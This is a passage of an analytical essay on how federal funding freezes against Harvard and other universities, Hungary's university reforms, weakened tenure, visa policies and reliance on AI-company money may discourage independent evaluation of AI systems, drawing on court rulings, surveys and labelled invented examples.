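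Harvard refused on 14 April. Within hours the task force froze $2.2 billion in grants and $60 million in contracts. On 5 May the education secretary, Linda McMahon, told Harvard it would get no new grants. Officials compiled a spreadsheet of 1,056 Harvard grants and sent agencies a template for termination letters. Harvard eventually received termination notices for more than 950 projects. Almost all the letters cited antisemitism on campus, and none gave a reason specific to the project.

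Agency experts could do little to protect work they valued. A Harvard team was developing ways to collect and preserve biological samples in remote places, so that the military could spot new biological threats. The contracting director at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, begged her superiors to spare the grant, calling the team the programme's top performer. Judge Burroughs found no sign that the defence secretary responded. DARPA staff kept asking the researchers for samples and updates after the grant had supposedly been terminated, and in July the agency paid Harvard's bill of about $373,000, which included work done after the termination.

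### The civil-rights case for the freeze

The government had serious grounds for concern. In a report published that April, Harvard's own task force described an "alienating and hostile atmosphere" for many Jewish and Israeli students, and Burroughs agreed that Harvard should have dealt with antisemitism better. Some of the other demands also had a basis in law, since the Supreme Court had ruled in 2023 that Harvard's use of race in admissions was illegal. The government also made a broader argument about accountability, telling Harvard that "an investment is not an entitlement", and few taxpayers would want to support a university that tolerated harassment.

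Congress has laid down how agencies may act on such concerns. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Before an agency cuts funding under Title VI, it must:

1. tell the recipient what it has done wrong;
2. determine that the recipient will not comply voluntarily;
3. offer a hearing and make an express finding on the record;
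4. limit the cut to the particular programme, or part of it, where it found the violation;
5. report to Congress and wait 30 days.

The fourth step protects unrelated laboratories. If Harvard had mishandled complaints in one school, an agency following this procedure could not have used that finding to stop a chatbot study in another.

The agencies took none of these steps. Their lawyers argued that the agencies did not have to, because a general regulation lets an agency end grants that no longer serve its priorities. They added that it would be odd for an institution accused of discrimination to have more protection than one that lost a grant for an ordinary policy reason. Burroughs answered that Congress had written the procedure for exactly this situation, and that it keeps agencies from labeling an institution discriminatory before anyone has established the facts.

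Burroughs also held that the government had punished Harvard for protected speech. The task force had cited "Harvard's statement today" when it announced the freeze. Only one of the ten sets of reforms dealt specifically with antisemitism. She found no evidence that officials had carried out the review they announced or weighed the value of any grant. Nor had they checked whether particular laboratories had done anything wrong. In May Trump had said of Harvard that "every time they fight, they lose another $250 million". Burroughs concluded that the government had used antisemitism as a "smokescreen" for an ideological attack. Her finding that officials skipped the Title VI procedure does not depend on their motives, which may have been mixed.

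The agencies kept cutting Harvard's funding after April, and the ruling of 3 September 2025 restored more than $2.6 billion, according to the Associated Press report *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (Casey and Thanawala, 2026). In its final *Judgment* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts permanently barred the agencies from cutting Harvard's funding in retaliation for its speech, or from cutting it over discrimination without following Title VI. The government can still investigate Harvard and cut its funding through the proper procedure.

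In March 2026 the Justice Department sued Harvard, alleging "deliberate indifference" to antisemitism. Another judge dismissed the case in August, and the government appealed. In November a judge also dismissed a suit for Harvard's admissions data because the government had again skipped required steps, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses DOJ's Harvard Admissions Data Suit For Now*. That dismissal was procedural and does not clear Harvard of wrongdoing.

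### Which court can restore a grant

On appeal, the government has mostly stopped defending the freeze and instead argues that Harvard sued in the wrong court. The outcome will help decide whether any American university can recover its grants soon enough for them to be useful.

Nobody can sue the United States unless Congress has consented, which it has done in two relevant laws. The Administrative Procedure Act lets district courts, the ordinary federal courts, set aside unlawful decisions by agencies. The Tucker Act sends contract claims against the government to the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court in Washington. A district court can't hear a claim that is really about a contract. To decide whether a claim is about a contract, judges look at where the claimed right comes from and what the plaintiff wants the court to do.

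The government says this is a contract claim because Harvard's right to the money comes from its grant agreements and Harvard wants the government to pay. Harvard says its rights come from the Constitution and Title VI, and that it wants an order against retaliation. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, since an order to stop retaliating would also lead the government to pay.

The court that hears a case largely determines what a university can win. The Court of Federal Claims can award damages, but it cannot order the government to keep funding a grant or protect the money while a case continues, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Burroughs noted that it also cannot hear free-speech claims, because the First Amendment does not itself oblige the government to pay anyone. If the government is right, a university might have to go to two courts,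 asking one to declare that officials had punished its speech and the other to award money without considering that punishment.

The Supreme Court's emergency order of August 2025 in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* made the question harder. The case concerned about $800 million in terminated grants and the policy documents behind the terminations. Four justices thought the whole dispute belonged in district court, and four thought it belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote, as the law firm Blank Rome explains. In the only opinion that explains the split, she held that a district court could review the policy documents but probably could not review the terminations.

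Burroughs had to apply that order less than two weeks later. She treated the two freeze orders as policy documents and sorted Harvard's main claims as follows.

| Claim | Against the freeze orders | Against the termination letters |
|---|---|---|
| The government punished protected speech | District court | District court |
| The agencies ignored Title VI | District court | District court |
| The decision was arbitrary | District court | Court of Federal Claims |

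The Supreme Court had considered claims that an agency failed to explain a decision. Harvard won because its two strongest claims were of a different kind. A university whose only complaint was that an agency had ended a grant for no good reason would be in the bottom right-hand cell.

In March 2026, the First Circuit, the appeals court in Boston, gave the government some support in a case that several states brought over a general pause in federal grants. It held that the pause was arbitrary but that the district judge had no authority to order the government to pay the withheld money. The law firm Feldesman's commentary, *Another Federal Court Kicks Grant Terminations to Court of Federal Claims* (2026), points out that the Court of Federal Claims might not be able to repair the harm either.

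Three judges of the same court heard the Harvard appeal on 5 October 2026. The government's lawyer, Michael Velchik, accepted that district courts can hear free-speech claims but denied that they can restore terminated grants, as Moody (2026) reports in *3 Takeaways From the Harvard v. Trump Appeal Hearings*. "There's no First Amendment right to money," he told the judges. Harvard's lawyer, Paul Clement, replied that it made no sense to separate the terminations from the freeze, because they were part of a campaign that also included an attempt to stop Harvard from enrolling foreign students.

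The judges seemed unconvinced by Velchik. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that Judge Sandra Lynch told him there had been no findings and no investigation. The First Circuit does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026, and sceptical questions are only a rough guide to how judges will vote. The losing side will probably ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

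### Columbia's settlement

Columbia University chose to negotiate with the government. Federal agencies announced a review of its funding on 3 March 2025 without citing any specific allegation of harassment, according to *Plaintiffs Statement of Material Facts* (2025), which AAUP, the professors' association, filed in its own suit over Harvard. Four days later the government cancelled about $400 million in Columbia's grants and contracts. Columbia soon agreed to tighten its rules on protests and to have a senior administrator review its Middle Eastern studies programmes. In July it settled, agreeing to pay the government $200 million over three years and a further $21 million to resolve claims of discrimination against Jewish employees, without admitting wrongdoing.

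In return, Columbia regained most of the cancelled grants and could compete for new ones. It also accepted an independent monitor for three years and agreed to share admissions data. Under the agreement, the government gained no authority over hiring, admissions decisions or academic speech. That clause protects Columbia, and the government's demands of Harvard included nothing like it. The monitor may still make administrators more careful than the agreement requires, particularly since the government could withhold money again.

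A university president could reasonably defend either choice. Columbia's scientists got most of their money back within five months and without the risk of losing in court, but the university paid a large sum to recover grants that its researchers had already won on merit. Harvard paid nothing to the government and kept control of its departments, but it could afford to wait partly because it has the largest endowment of any university. An appeals court may still undo Harvard's victory, and the injunction protects only Harvard.

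### The University of California

At the end of July 2025 the government suspended $584 million in research grants at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), saying the university had been deliberately indifferent to the harassment of Jewish and Israeli students. On 8 August the Justice Department asked for more than $1 billion to settle. According to Zdencanovic and Myers, who work at UCLA, it also made demands about student protests, gender identity in sports, and race-based admissions and scholarships. James Milliken, president of the University of California system, said a payment that large would "completely devastate" it.

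Professors did more than the university's leaders to get the money back. UCLA researchers were already covered by *Thakur v. Trump*, the suit over terminated grants, and Judge Rita Lin restored most of the suspended money in that case in August and September. In November, she barred the government from using funding threats to force its demands on the university, in a separate case brought by faculty groups. The Daily Bruin's *One year after $584 million federal funding freeze, UCLA research still recovering* (2026) reports continuing career setbacks and funding delays from the interruption.

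In April 2026 NSF suspended 18 grants at Berkeley, another campus of the same university, saying researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they had received none, according to *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026), an article for Grant Witness, a project that tracks disrupted grants. The government has a legitimate interest in foreign funding because American universities must report large foreign gifts and contracts, and the Education Department had been investigating Berkeley's reports since 2025. If NSF's complaint was about the university's own paperwork, the researchers could be right that they had nothing to disclose.

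Ross suspects that the government wanted a new way to put pressure on a university whose faculty kept winning in court. Two of the 18 grants were among those that NSF had terminated in 2025 and restored under Judge Lin's order, and the 18 covered a wide range of subjects. These facts suggest such a motive but do not prove it. Suspension is a problem whatever the motive. It does not formally end a grant, so it does not appear in public grant records, and outsiders learn of it only if a researcher speaks up. It may also be harder to challenge than a termination, since courts generally review only an agency's final decisions. But Burroughs counted Harvard's freeze as final because it took effect almost immediately, and another judge could treat an indefinite suspension the same way.

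In August 2026, the Pentagon made a broader demand, ordering UCLA to review its foreign partnerships or risk becoming ineligible for future research money, according to Daily Bruin's *Pentagon orders UCLA to audit foreign ties, threatens to cut research funding* (2026). Ruskin (2026) reports in *Trump's Department of War Orders Audit of Cal* that Berkeley was also among 30 universities facing this threat and had until the end of the month to supply its information.

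| University | Money withheld | What it kept or regained | What it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | $2.2 billion in grants at first | Its grants, subject to appeal, and control over hiring and teaching | Nearly five months of normal funding, and the cost of litigation |
| Columbia | About $400 million | Most of its grants, and formal control over hiring and teaching | $221 million, and three years free of outside monitoring |
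| UCLA | $584 million | Most of its grants, by court order | Research time, and some researchers' career prospects |
| Berkeley | 18 NSF grants | The awards themselves, since NSF did not end them | Use of the money during the suspension, for two projects a second time |

### Hungary's changes of ownership and control

In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government relied more on changing the law about who could run a university than on withholding grants. In April 2017 parliament required universities from outside Europe to teach in their home country as well, and to operate under an agreement between the two governments. The government said it wanted all foreign universities to follow the same rules. In practice the law mainly affected Central European University (CEU), which the financier George Soros, an opponent of Orbán, had founded in Budapest. CEU had American accreditation but did not teach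 in the United States. It then arranged some teaching in New York State, but the Hungarian government would not sign the agreement it needed, and in 2018 CEU announced that it would move its American degree programmes to Vienna.

The European Union's highest court ruled in October 2020 that the law had breached EU law. CEU had tried to avoid moving, but by then it had been teaching in Vienna for a year. Harvard, by contrast, got its ruling in less than five months.

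In 2019 the government next took research institutes with several thousand staff away from the Hungarian Academy of Sciences and moved them into a new network. It said it wanted public research to contribute more to innovation and the economy, a common aim for governments. The government and the Academy each chose half of the ordinary members of the network's governing board, and the prime minister appointed the chair. One of the institutes was SZTAKI, a leading centre for computer science and AI, whose researchers came under the new board because of a dispute about the whole Academy.

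Starting with Corvinus University in 2019, the Hungarian government also handed most state universities to foundations, promising the universities more flexibility and better pay than civil-service rules allowed. The government chose the first trustees, who included serving ministers, and most could stay indefinitely and fill later vacancies themselves. Trustees friendly to the government could therefore keep their power over a university after the government lost an election, while control over the university's budget would pass to the next government.

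In December 2022 the EU's member states barred new EU money for these foundations and the universities they ran, because Hungary had too few safeguards against conflicts of interest. The ministers soon left the boards, but the EU judged Hungary's reforms insufficient and kept the ban. Researchers at about 20 universities could not get new grants from the EU's main research programme, and their students lost access to the EU's exchange scheme. The EU meant to protect public money from political control, but the ban affected scientists who had not chosen their trustees, much as the Harvard freeze affected those who had no part in campus discipline.

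Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won the two-thirds majority needed to change the laws protecting the foundations. The new government can therefore replace the trustees and try to end the EU ban. The effects on people's careers will be harder to undo. By the election, CEU had been teaching in Vienna for more than six years, and many of its staff and students had no reason to move back.

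### How a dispute elsewhere reaches an AI evaluation group

None of Burroughs's examples is an evaluation of an AI system, although she says her list is incomplete. The closest is a predictive model to help emergency doctors decide whether to admit suicidal veterans to hospital, for which officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs had begun to cut funding. Someone has to test such a model before doctors can rely on it, much as the Mount Sinai team tested ChatGPT Health's responses to suicidal thoughts. At UCLA, the suspensions stopped the main grant of the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics, whose programmes include the mathematics of machine learning, although nobody had accused the institute of antisemitism.

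A hypothetical example shows how the damage could build up. A professor, a research engineer and three students test medical chatbots on a federal grant that pays $40,000 a month. On 14 April, the government freezes the university's grants over its handling of protests. The university offers the group $100,000 in emergency money, which lasts until the end of June, and the engineer leaves for a company in July. A court restores the grant on 3 September, the date of the Harvard ruling. Keeping the group together until then would have taken about $187,000, which is $87,000 more than the university offered.

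If the case had gone to the Court of Federal Claims, the university might have recovered some of the money in damages, but not soon enough to finish the test on time. The company might have replaced the chatbot by then. The loss would also be hard to trace, because the group would publish one fewer paper and its files would contain no letter objecting to its work.

The cuts also affect administrators. At a press conference outside the Boston courthouse before the October hearing, Kirsten Weld, a historian who co-chairs Harvard's AAUP chapter, described paralysis and confusion on campus as the cuts began, according to Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). A dean who has just spent months trying to recover frozen grants may be more wary of a proposal to test whether chatbots favour one political party, or whether a product the government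 has bought is unsafe. Even if the project is excellent and legal, a hostile headline about it might now put hundreds of other grants at risk. The dean could weaken the project without forbidding it, by approving it slowly, asking the researchers to leave out the most sensitive comparison, or spending emergency money on another laboratory.

No court ruling about Harvard shows that deans have treated AI evaluators in this way, so this step remains an inference. It is based on the same incentive that made CDC officials avoid gun research. The CDC risked its own injury-prevention budget, but a university that approves one controversial study may risk the work of colleagues in every other department.

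## Insecure jobs, visas and self-censorship

Spitalniak (2026) reports in *US higher ed faces mounting attacks on academic freedom, report warns* that the international network Scholars at Risk counted at least 40 attacks on academic freedom in the United States between July 2025 and June 2026. Such a count can't include projects that researchers dropped before proposing them. Finding out how often researchers censor themselves mostly requires asking them and deciding how far to trust their answers. Some researchers also risk losing much more than others.

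### Why the same threat deters some researchers more

A tenured professor who publishes an unwelcome test of a chatbot might lose a grant or spend months answering questions from Congress, but tenure makes her hard to dismiss. A postdoctoral researcher has a temporary contract, which the university can decline to renew without giving a reason. A foreign researcher who loses a job may also have to leave the country. Someone on an H-1B visa, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change to another visa or leave.

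An example with invented figures shows how much job and visa security matter. A tenured professor who is a US citizen and a foreign postdoctoral researcher on a one-year contract are each thinking of testing whether chatbots repeat false claims about elections. Each expects the paper to bring career benefits worth $3,000, and each faces a 5% chance of a penalty. A penalty would cost the professor $20,000 in lost summer pay and legal advice, so her expected cost is 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000. That is less than the benefit, so she goes ahead. A penalty would cost the postdoctoral researcher $200,000, because he would lose his job, his right to stay and several years of progress. His expected cost is 0.05 × $200,000 = $10,000, which is more than the benefit, so he decides against the study.

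Now suppose the chance of a penalty depends on a new rule against "censorship". If the rule clearly doesn't cover chatbot tests, the chance is 1%, since officials can still make mistakes. If it clearly covers them, the chance is 9%. If the wording is vague and both readings seem equally likely, the chance is 5%, the average of the two.

| How the rule reads (invented figures) | Chance of a penalty | Expected cost to the professor | Expected cost to the postdoctoral researcher |
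|---|---|---|---|
| It clearly leaves chatbot tests alone | 1% | $200 | $2,000 |
| It could mean either | 5% | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| It clearly covers chatbot tests | 9% | $1,800 | $18,000 |

The professor goes ahead in every row. The postdoctoral researcher goes ahead only in the first, so the vague rule stops him even though it might not apply to his work. With these figures, he would have to be about 94% sure that it did not apply for the test to be worth doing.

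Real people don't make these calculations, and some accept large risks for work they think important. A postdoctoral researcher with AI skills may also be able to move to a company, although a foreigner needs an employer willing to sponsor a visa. On the other hand, the professor's security may not save the project. If she was relying on the postdoctoral researcher to build and run the test, she may drop the project because he has withdrawn, or to protect him.

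Losing a grant also harms people in temporary posts more. A professor who loses a grant usually keeps her salary, but a postdoctoral fellow's salary comes from the fellowship. In April 2025 NSF terminated Maddy Jalbert's postdoctoral fellowship, which funded her tests of ways to counter online misinformation. The science magazine Eos (2025) reported, from her own account, that she was eight months into a two-year appointment. The Stanford Internet Observatory's research manager also left when the university did not renew her contract.

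### Who does the testing

Students and temporary staff do much of the practical work in academic science, and this seems true of AI evaluation too. The ChatGPT Health study's first two authors were junior. Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when she co-wrote *Gender Shades* (2018), which showed that commercial face-analysis systems misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Dan Hendrycks was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he led the work on MMLU, a knowledge test whose results AI companies quoted for years. Two Princeton graduate students, Carlos Jimenez and John Yang, led SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software faults.

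These famous examples don't show what share of evaluations students lead. Official surveys don't count AI evaluators separately, but figures for larger groups give a rough idea of how secure evaluators are. In NSF's surveys from the early 2020s, people on temporary visas earned more than half of American doctorates in computer science and held more than half of postdoctoral posts in science, engineering and health. The share born abroad is higher because it also includes immigrants who have become citizens or permanent residents.

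According to the AAUP, 68% of American faculty held contingent appointments in the autumn of 2021, up from about 47% in 1987. About 24% had full-time tenured jobs. The 68% figure is a poor estimate of the share in AI laboratories, because nearly half of all faculty work part-time and many part-time faculty mainly teach. But a laboratory led by a tenured professor may consist almost entirely of people without tenure, since students and most research staff are not eligible for it.

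### States that have weakened tenure

Several states have made tenure at their public universities less secure. A 2022 Florida law let the state university system's board require a review of every tenured professor every five years. Under the board's rules, a professor rated unsatisfactory receives notice of termination, and one who falls short of expectations has up to a year to improve. In 2023 the Texas Senate voted to end tenure for newly hired professors. The final law kept tenure, but it requires a review at least every six years and allows dismissal on broad grounds, including unprofessional conduct that harms the university.

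Indiana's 2024 law bears more directly on what professors say. University boards must review tenured faculty every five years and consider, among other things, whether they have fostered free inquiry and "intellectual diversity". A professor who fails the review can lose pay, rank or the job. The law also forbids boards from counting a professor's research, dissent or criticism of the university's leaders against her, so as written it should protect a professor who publishes a controversial AI evaluation. Ohio's 2025 law requires annual evaluations, and a professor who repeatedly fails in the same area must undergo a review that can end in dismissal. The Ohio law also bars faculty unions from bargaining over tenure and evaluation.

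Supporters of these laws say that taxpayers should not have to pay people who have stopped doing their jobs. That is a fair aim, and many universities already reviewed tenured staff. A review threatens independence if the reviewers can use vague criteria to punish a conclusion, or if the professor cannot appeal to an impartial body. In 2023 Florida made a university president's decision final in faculty grievances, so faculty could no longer take a dismissal to an outside arbitrator. In the invented example, a law like this would put the professor's job at risk as well as her grant, so she would have to be almost as cautious as the postdoctoral researcher.

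None of these laws covers private universities such as Stanford, and their full effect may take years to appear because most reviews happen only every five or six years.

### What researchers say they avoid

The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens carried out the classic study of academic fear in the spring of 1955, a few months after the Senate censured Joseph McCarthy. Their interviewers questioned 2,451 social scientists at 165 American colleges. In *The Academic Mind* (1958), Lazarsfeld and Thielens reported that nearly half of the respondents showed some apprehension, meaning that they worried about how their political opinions might affect them or had become more careful. Far fewer, about 9%, said they had recently toned down something they wrote for fear of causing controversy.

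In 2024 the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, asked more than 6,000 faculty at 55 American universities a similar question, and 35% said they had toned down their writing. That is almost four times the share in 1955, but fear may not have risen as much. The 2024 respondents came from all subjects and answered online, while the 1955 respondents were social scientists interviewed in person, who may have been less willing to admit to caution. Today's faculty may also be thinking of students and colleagues as much as of politicians. A survey that measures only worry will probably exaggerate the loss to research, because people who worry don't always change their behaviour.

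Ithaka S+R, a non-profit research group, surveyed American academics between September and November 2025 and analysed 4,003 responses. In its report, *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield, 2026), 20% of respondents said they had avoided certain research topics in the past five years because of changes in state law or policy. The figure was 29% in the 21 states with laws or policies that restrict teaching on "divisive concepts" such as racial and gender identity. These restrictions are mostly different from the tenure laws, although some states have both.

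The respondents were more worried than constrained. In the 21 states, 48% said that the laws limited their academic freedom in research, which means that many felt limited without having avoided a topic. At public universities in those states, 66% reported at least one of four effects. These included both believing that the law limited them and applying for a job outside academia, so the figure does not mean that two-thirds had changed their research.

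The sample has serious weaknesses. Ithaka S+R emailed 225,663 addresses and had a response rate of 2.98%. If researchers who had avoided a topic were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true figure would be about 11% rather than the reported 20%. If they were half as likely to reply, perhaps because they feared being identified, it would be about 33%. However, the questionnaire was mainly about collaboration, motives and support for research, so it was less likely than a survey on academic freedom to attract people with a grievance.

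The survey hardly represents AI evaluators, since only 73 respondents were computer scientists. Their odds of having avoided a topic were 1.09 times those of social scientists, but with so few respondents the true ratio could easily be well below or above one. The mailing list came from records of who taught courses, so it probably missed many of the postdoctoral researchers, engineers and students who build tests but do not teach, and who have the least job security.

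Self-reports are hard to interpret even in a good sample. People who dislike a law may tick a box to protest against it, and those who gave up an idea years ago may have forgotten why. "Certain topics" could mean one awkward question or a whole career's work. The state figures are another reason for caution. The 21 states have about two-fifths of the country's population, and if they also supplied two-fifths of the respondents, about 14% of those in the other states must have said that they avoided topics because of changes in state law. Some of them may have moved recently or feared a future law, but others were perhaps expressing a general unease.

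The question behind the 20% figure concerned only state law and policy, so the figure does not measure federal pressure. Ruediger and colleagues asked separately about federal grants, and 8% said they had lost one in 2025, whether or not they later got it back. The researchers did not ask whether anyone had avoided a topic for fear of losing a grant or visa.

Earlier surveys had mixed results. In Ithaka S+R's national teaching survey in early 2024, most instructors did not report feeling unsafe or uncomfortable when discussing sensitive topics, according to The EDU Ledger's news report *Survey*. In another survey, which the AAUP and two partners ran that winter, faculty in states with "divisive concepts" laws reported more concern and self-censorship than faculty elsewhere, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Academic Freedom Under Strain as One-Third of Faculty Report Growing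 Restrictions*. The 2025 survey found a similar gap between states. Such laws probably push some researchers away from sensitive subjects, but neither the 20% nor the 29% is precise, and nobody can yet give a figure for AI evaluation.

How researchers respond to a threat may depend on whom they trust. On a five-point scale, respondents in the 21 states rated their department heads 4.12 on average for defending their freedom to do research, but their governing boards only 2.62. Lazarsfeld and Thielens had found that professors were less apprehensive at colleges where they thought the administration would stand up for them. A researcher who expects the board to give way will probably think a penalty is more likely, even if the law is no stricter than before.

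### Does tenure make research bolder?

If insecurity makes researchers cautious, tenure should make them bolder. The largest test of this idea is *Tenure and research trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025). It followed 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines who received tenure between 2012 and 2015, and compared their publications in the five years before and after tenure.

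They measured novelty in two ways. To see whether a topic was new to the researcher, they grouped each person's papers by shared references. About two-thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic after tenure, and almost all continued with at least one old one. To see whether a paper was new to science, they checked whether it cited combinations of earlier work that rarely appear together. The share of papers that were novel in this sense rose after tenure, while the share of "hit" papers, those among the most cited 5% in their field and year, fell.

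Tripodi and colleagues found more novelty and fewer hits after tenure, which is consistent with tenure encouraging risk, since bolder research should fail more often. But they say their results are correlational. Publication rates changed sharply around the year of tenure, while novelty rose without a clear break, so growing experience or wider contacts could explain some of the rise. The study also leaves out people who did not get tenure, and they may have taken the biggest risks.

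An earlier study of economists and finance professors is less encouraging. In *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* (2018), Jonathan Brogaard, Joseph Engelberg and Edward Van Wesep used citations to measure risk. Professors' output and the share of their papers that became highly cited both peaked around tenure and then fell for a decade, while the number of poorly cited papers rose. Bigger gambles should have produced more great successes as well as more failures. Both studies found fewer highly cited papers after tenure. Tripodi and colleagues provide better evidence that the work becomes more unusual, because they examined what the papers drew on as well as how often they were cited.

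Their study is also relevant to the state laws. Very few academics stopped publishing after tenure, and average output stayed close to its peak in ten of the 15 disciplines. It fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science. Legislators who worry about idle professors therefore have some reason for concern in some fields, but the typical tenured scientist keeps publishing.

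Neither study measured researchers' willingness to take political risks. A test can be politically risky without being scientifically novel. The Mount Sinai team used ordinary medical research methods, but a company or an official might still have objected to the result. To find out whether tenure protects that kind of work, a study would have to compare how often researchers with and without tenure publish findings that someone powerful dislikes. The closest evidence so far is the anecdotal contrast between Berkeley and Los Alamos over the loyalty oath.

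### Visas for researchers of online content

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions for foreigners "responsible for" censoring speech that the US Constitution protects. An internal memo extended them to people "complicit in" such censorship. Most of the memo's examples involved state power, such as threatening to arrest someone for activity on an American platform. In December a cable expanded the policy, telling consular officers to search H-1B applicants' work histories for involvement in subjects such as misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation, and "trust and safety", the industry's term for protecting users from abuse. If officers found any, they were to seek grounds for refusing the visa. Some university researchers also work on H-1B visas.

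Later that month Rubio barred five people from the country. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had threatened the social media company X with penalties under European law. The other four led private organisations. One of them, Imran Ahmed, the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, was living in the United States as a permanent resident, and Rubio declared him deportable. A court temporarily blocked his detention. The government objected to his group's research and campaigns about social media, but the group also tests AI systems. In August 2025 it published a study of how ChatGPT answered researchers posing as 13-year-olds.

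The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy on 14 July. His opinion in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) contains some of the most detailed evidence of self-censorship among technology researchers.

Emma Briant, a British visiting associate professor at the University of Notre Dame, said under oath that the policy had led her to censor her writing and public speaking. She considered the risk of detention even when invited to speak within the United States. An anonymous member missed the coalition's 2025 meeting in Berlin for fear of not being let back into the country. Others asked the coalition to remove their names from its website or declined to be named on its report about the state of their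 field. The coalition stopped holding events in the United States and split its annual meeting in two so that nobody would need to cross a border.

The government called this fear subjective and said the members had made their own choices. Boasberg replied that the government had already acted against the leaders of two member organisations and had warned others to "reverse course". The coalition had an interest in showing harm and chose which members gave evidence. But other people can check whether a researcher missed a meeting or took their name off a website, and researchers lose something by doing either. These actions are better evidence than survey answers, although they can't show how many researchers the policy affected.

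The opinion also shows how a policy with vague limits spreads fear. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said that someone with no ties to a foreign government who merely argued for content moderation "has nothing to fear from this policy". The lawyer could not reconcile that assurance with the December cases, since the government had linked none of the private researchers to any use of foreign state power. Boasberg wrote that if publishing reports and risk ratings could count as complicity in censorship, the policy had "no clear stopping point short of the field itself". A foreign researcher who tests whether chatbots spread election falsehoods could not have known whether the policy applied to her. The postdoctoral researcher in the middle row of the table is in this position.

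Boasberg accepted that the government may protect Americans from foreign officials who use state power to suppress their speech. But he objected that the policy mostly reached people for favouring more moderation, while those who wanted less had no comparable reason to worry. He therefore found that it probably violated the First Amendment by punishing one side of a debate. He did not decide whether it was also unlawfully vague, or whether the government could exclude or deport any particular person.

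The order suspends the policy for everyone, including researchers outside the coalition, but only while the case continues. On 4 November the court agreed with the coalition that the suspension also covered a disputed provision known as paragraph 8. In mid-November the case page *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, by the coalition's lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute, listed no appeal by the government. The institute says the government had earlier asked the court to dismiss the case.

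### A four-year limit for foreign students

Another visa dispute concerned how long foreign students and exchange visitors may stay in the United States. They can normally remain for as long as they stay in their programme and follow its rules. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a rule that would have admitted most of them for no more than four years. To stay longer, they would have had to apply for an extension. DHS said that fixed dates would give its officers regular chances to detect fraud and threats to national security, according to The Dispute Index's *DHS duration of status rule vacated* (2026).

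Although the rule did not target any subject or opinion, it would have affected AI evaluation because a typical American doctorate takes longer than four years. A foreign student would have needed an official's permission to finish, probably just as her first important papers were coming out. The official could have refused for almost any reason, and the student could not have asked anyone to review the decision. Rahman (2026) notes in *Judge Strikes Down Trump’s New Visa Limit on Foreign Students* that the rule would also have restricted students who wanted to change programmes. This might have discouraged a physicist, for example, from moving into AI.

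College associations and unions sued, and Judge F. Dennis Saylor of the federal court in Boston blocked the rule on 14 September, the day before it was due to take effect. He struck it down on 16 November. He wrote that DHS had not explained how an "unreviewable, completely discretionary renewal system" would do much to uncover fraud, or why its benefits outweighed the "immense costs" of abandoning the current one. Connolly and Rose (2026), in *Judge Rules Against Department of Homeland Security Four-Year Visa Cap*, also quote him as saying that DHS was discouraging the very activity Congress had meant to encourage.

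On 18 November it was still unclear whether DHS would appeal against the final ruling. The Dispute Index reports that DHS had already appealed against the September order, but that the appeals court put that case on hold on 13 November, before the final ruling. The old system remains in place, so foreign students can stay until they finish. But a student who begins a doctorate in 2027 may not finish until 2032 or later, and has to choose a research topic without knowing whether the limit will return.

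## Reliance on AI companies for money, computing power and access

Researchers who lose public money look for a replacement, and in AI much of the available money belongs to the companies whose products they test. Earlier federal cuts suggest that losing public money changes who funds researchers and what they produce. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Tania Babina and colleagues followed researchers at 22 American universities when federal funding for their narrow field temporarily fell sharply. The researchers published less and attracted more private money, which made up for part of the loss. They also produced more patents, which more often belonged to companies.

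That study covers many sciences and ends well before NSF's 2025 grant terminations. It makes a shift towards company money likely but can't be used to estimate its size. To measure the effect of the terminations on AI evaluation, researchers would have to compare groups that lost their grants with similar groups that kept them, and find out who funded each group afterwards.

An AI company can give an evaluator a grant, computing credits, access to its models, and a job. It can also withhold any of these, usually for ordinary commercial reasons, and researchers may plan their work with that possibility in mind.

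### Grants

A company that funds university research can decline to renew the grant. It rarely needs to ask anyone to change a result, because it can choose whom to fund. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a process called "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose views and methods already suit it and leaves them to work as they like. The money helps them publish and win promotion, so their approach spreads through the field.

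Suppose ten university groups each run ten tests of chatbots a year. Five groups use demanding methods and find a serious fault in 60% of their tests. The other five use milder methods and find one in 20%. Together they report faults in 40 of 100 tests. Then public funding ends, three of the demanding groups close, and a company's grants let each of the milder groups run 16 tests a year. The remaining groups still run 100 tests a year, but they now report faults in only 28, even though no researcher has changed a method or hidden a result.

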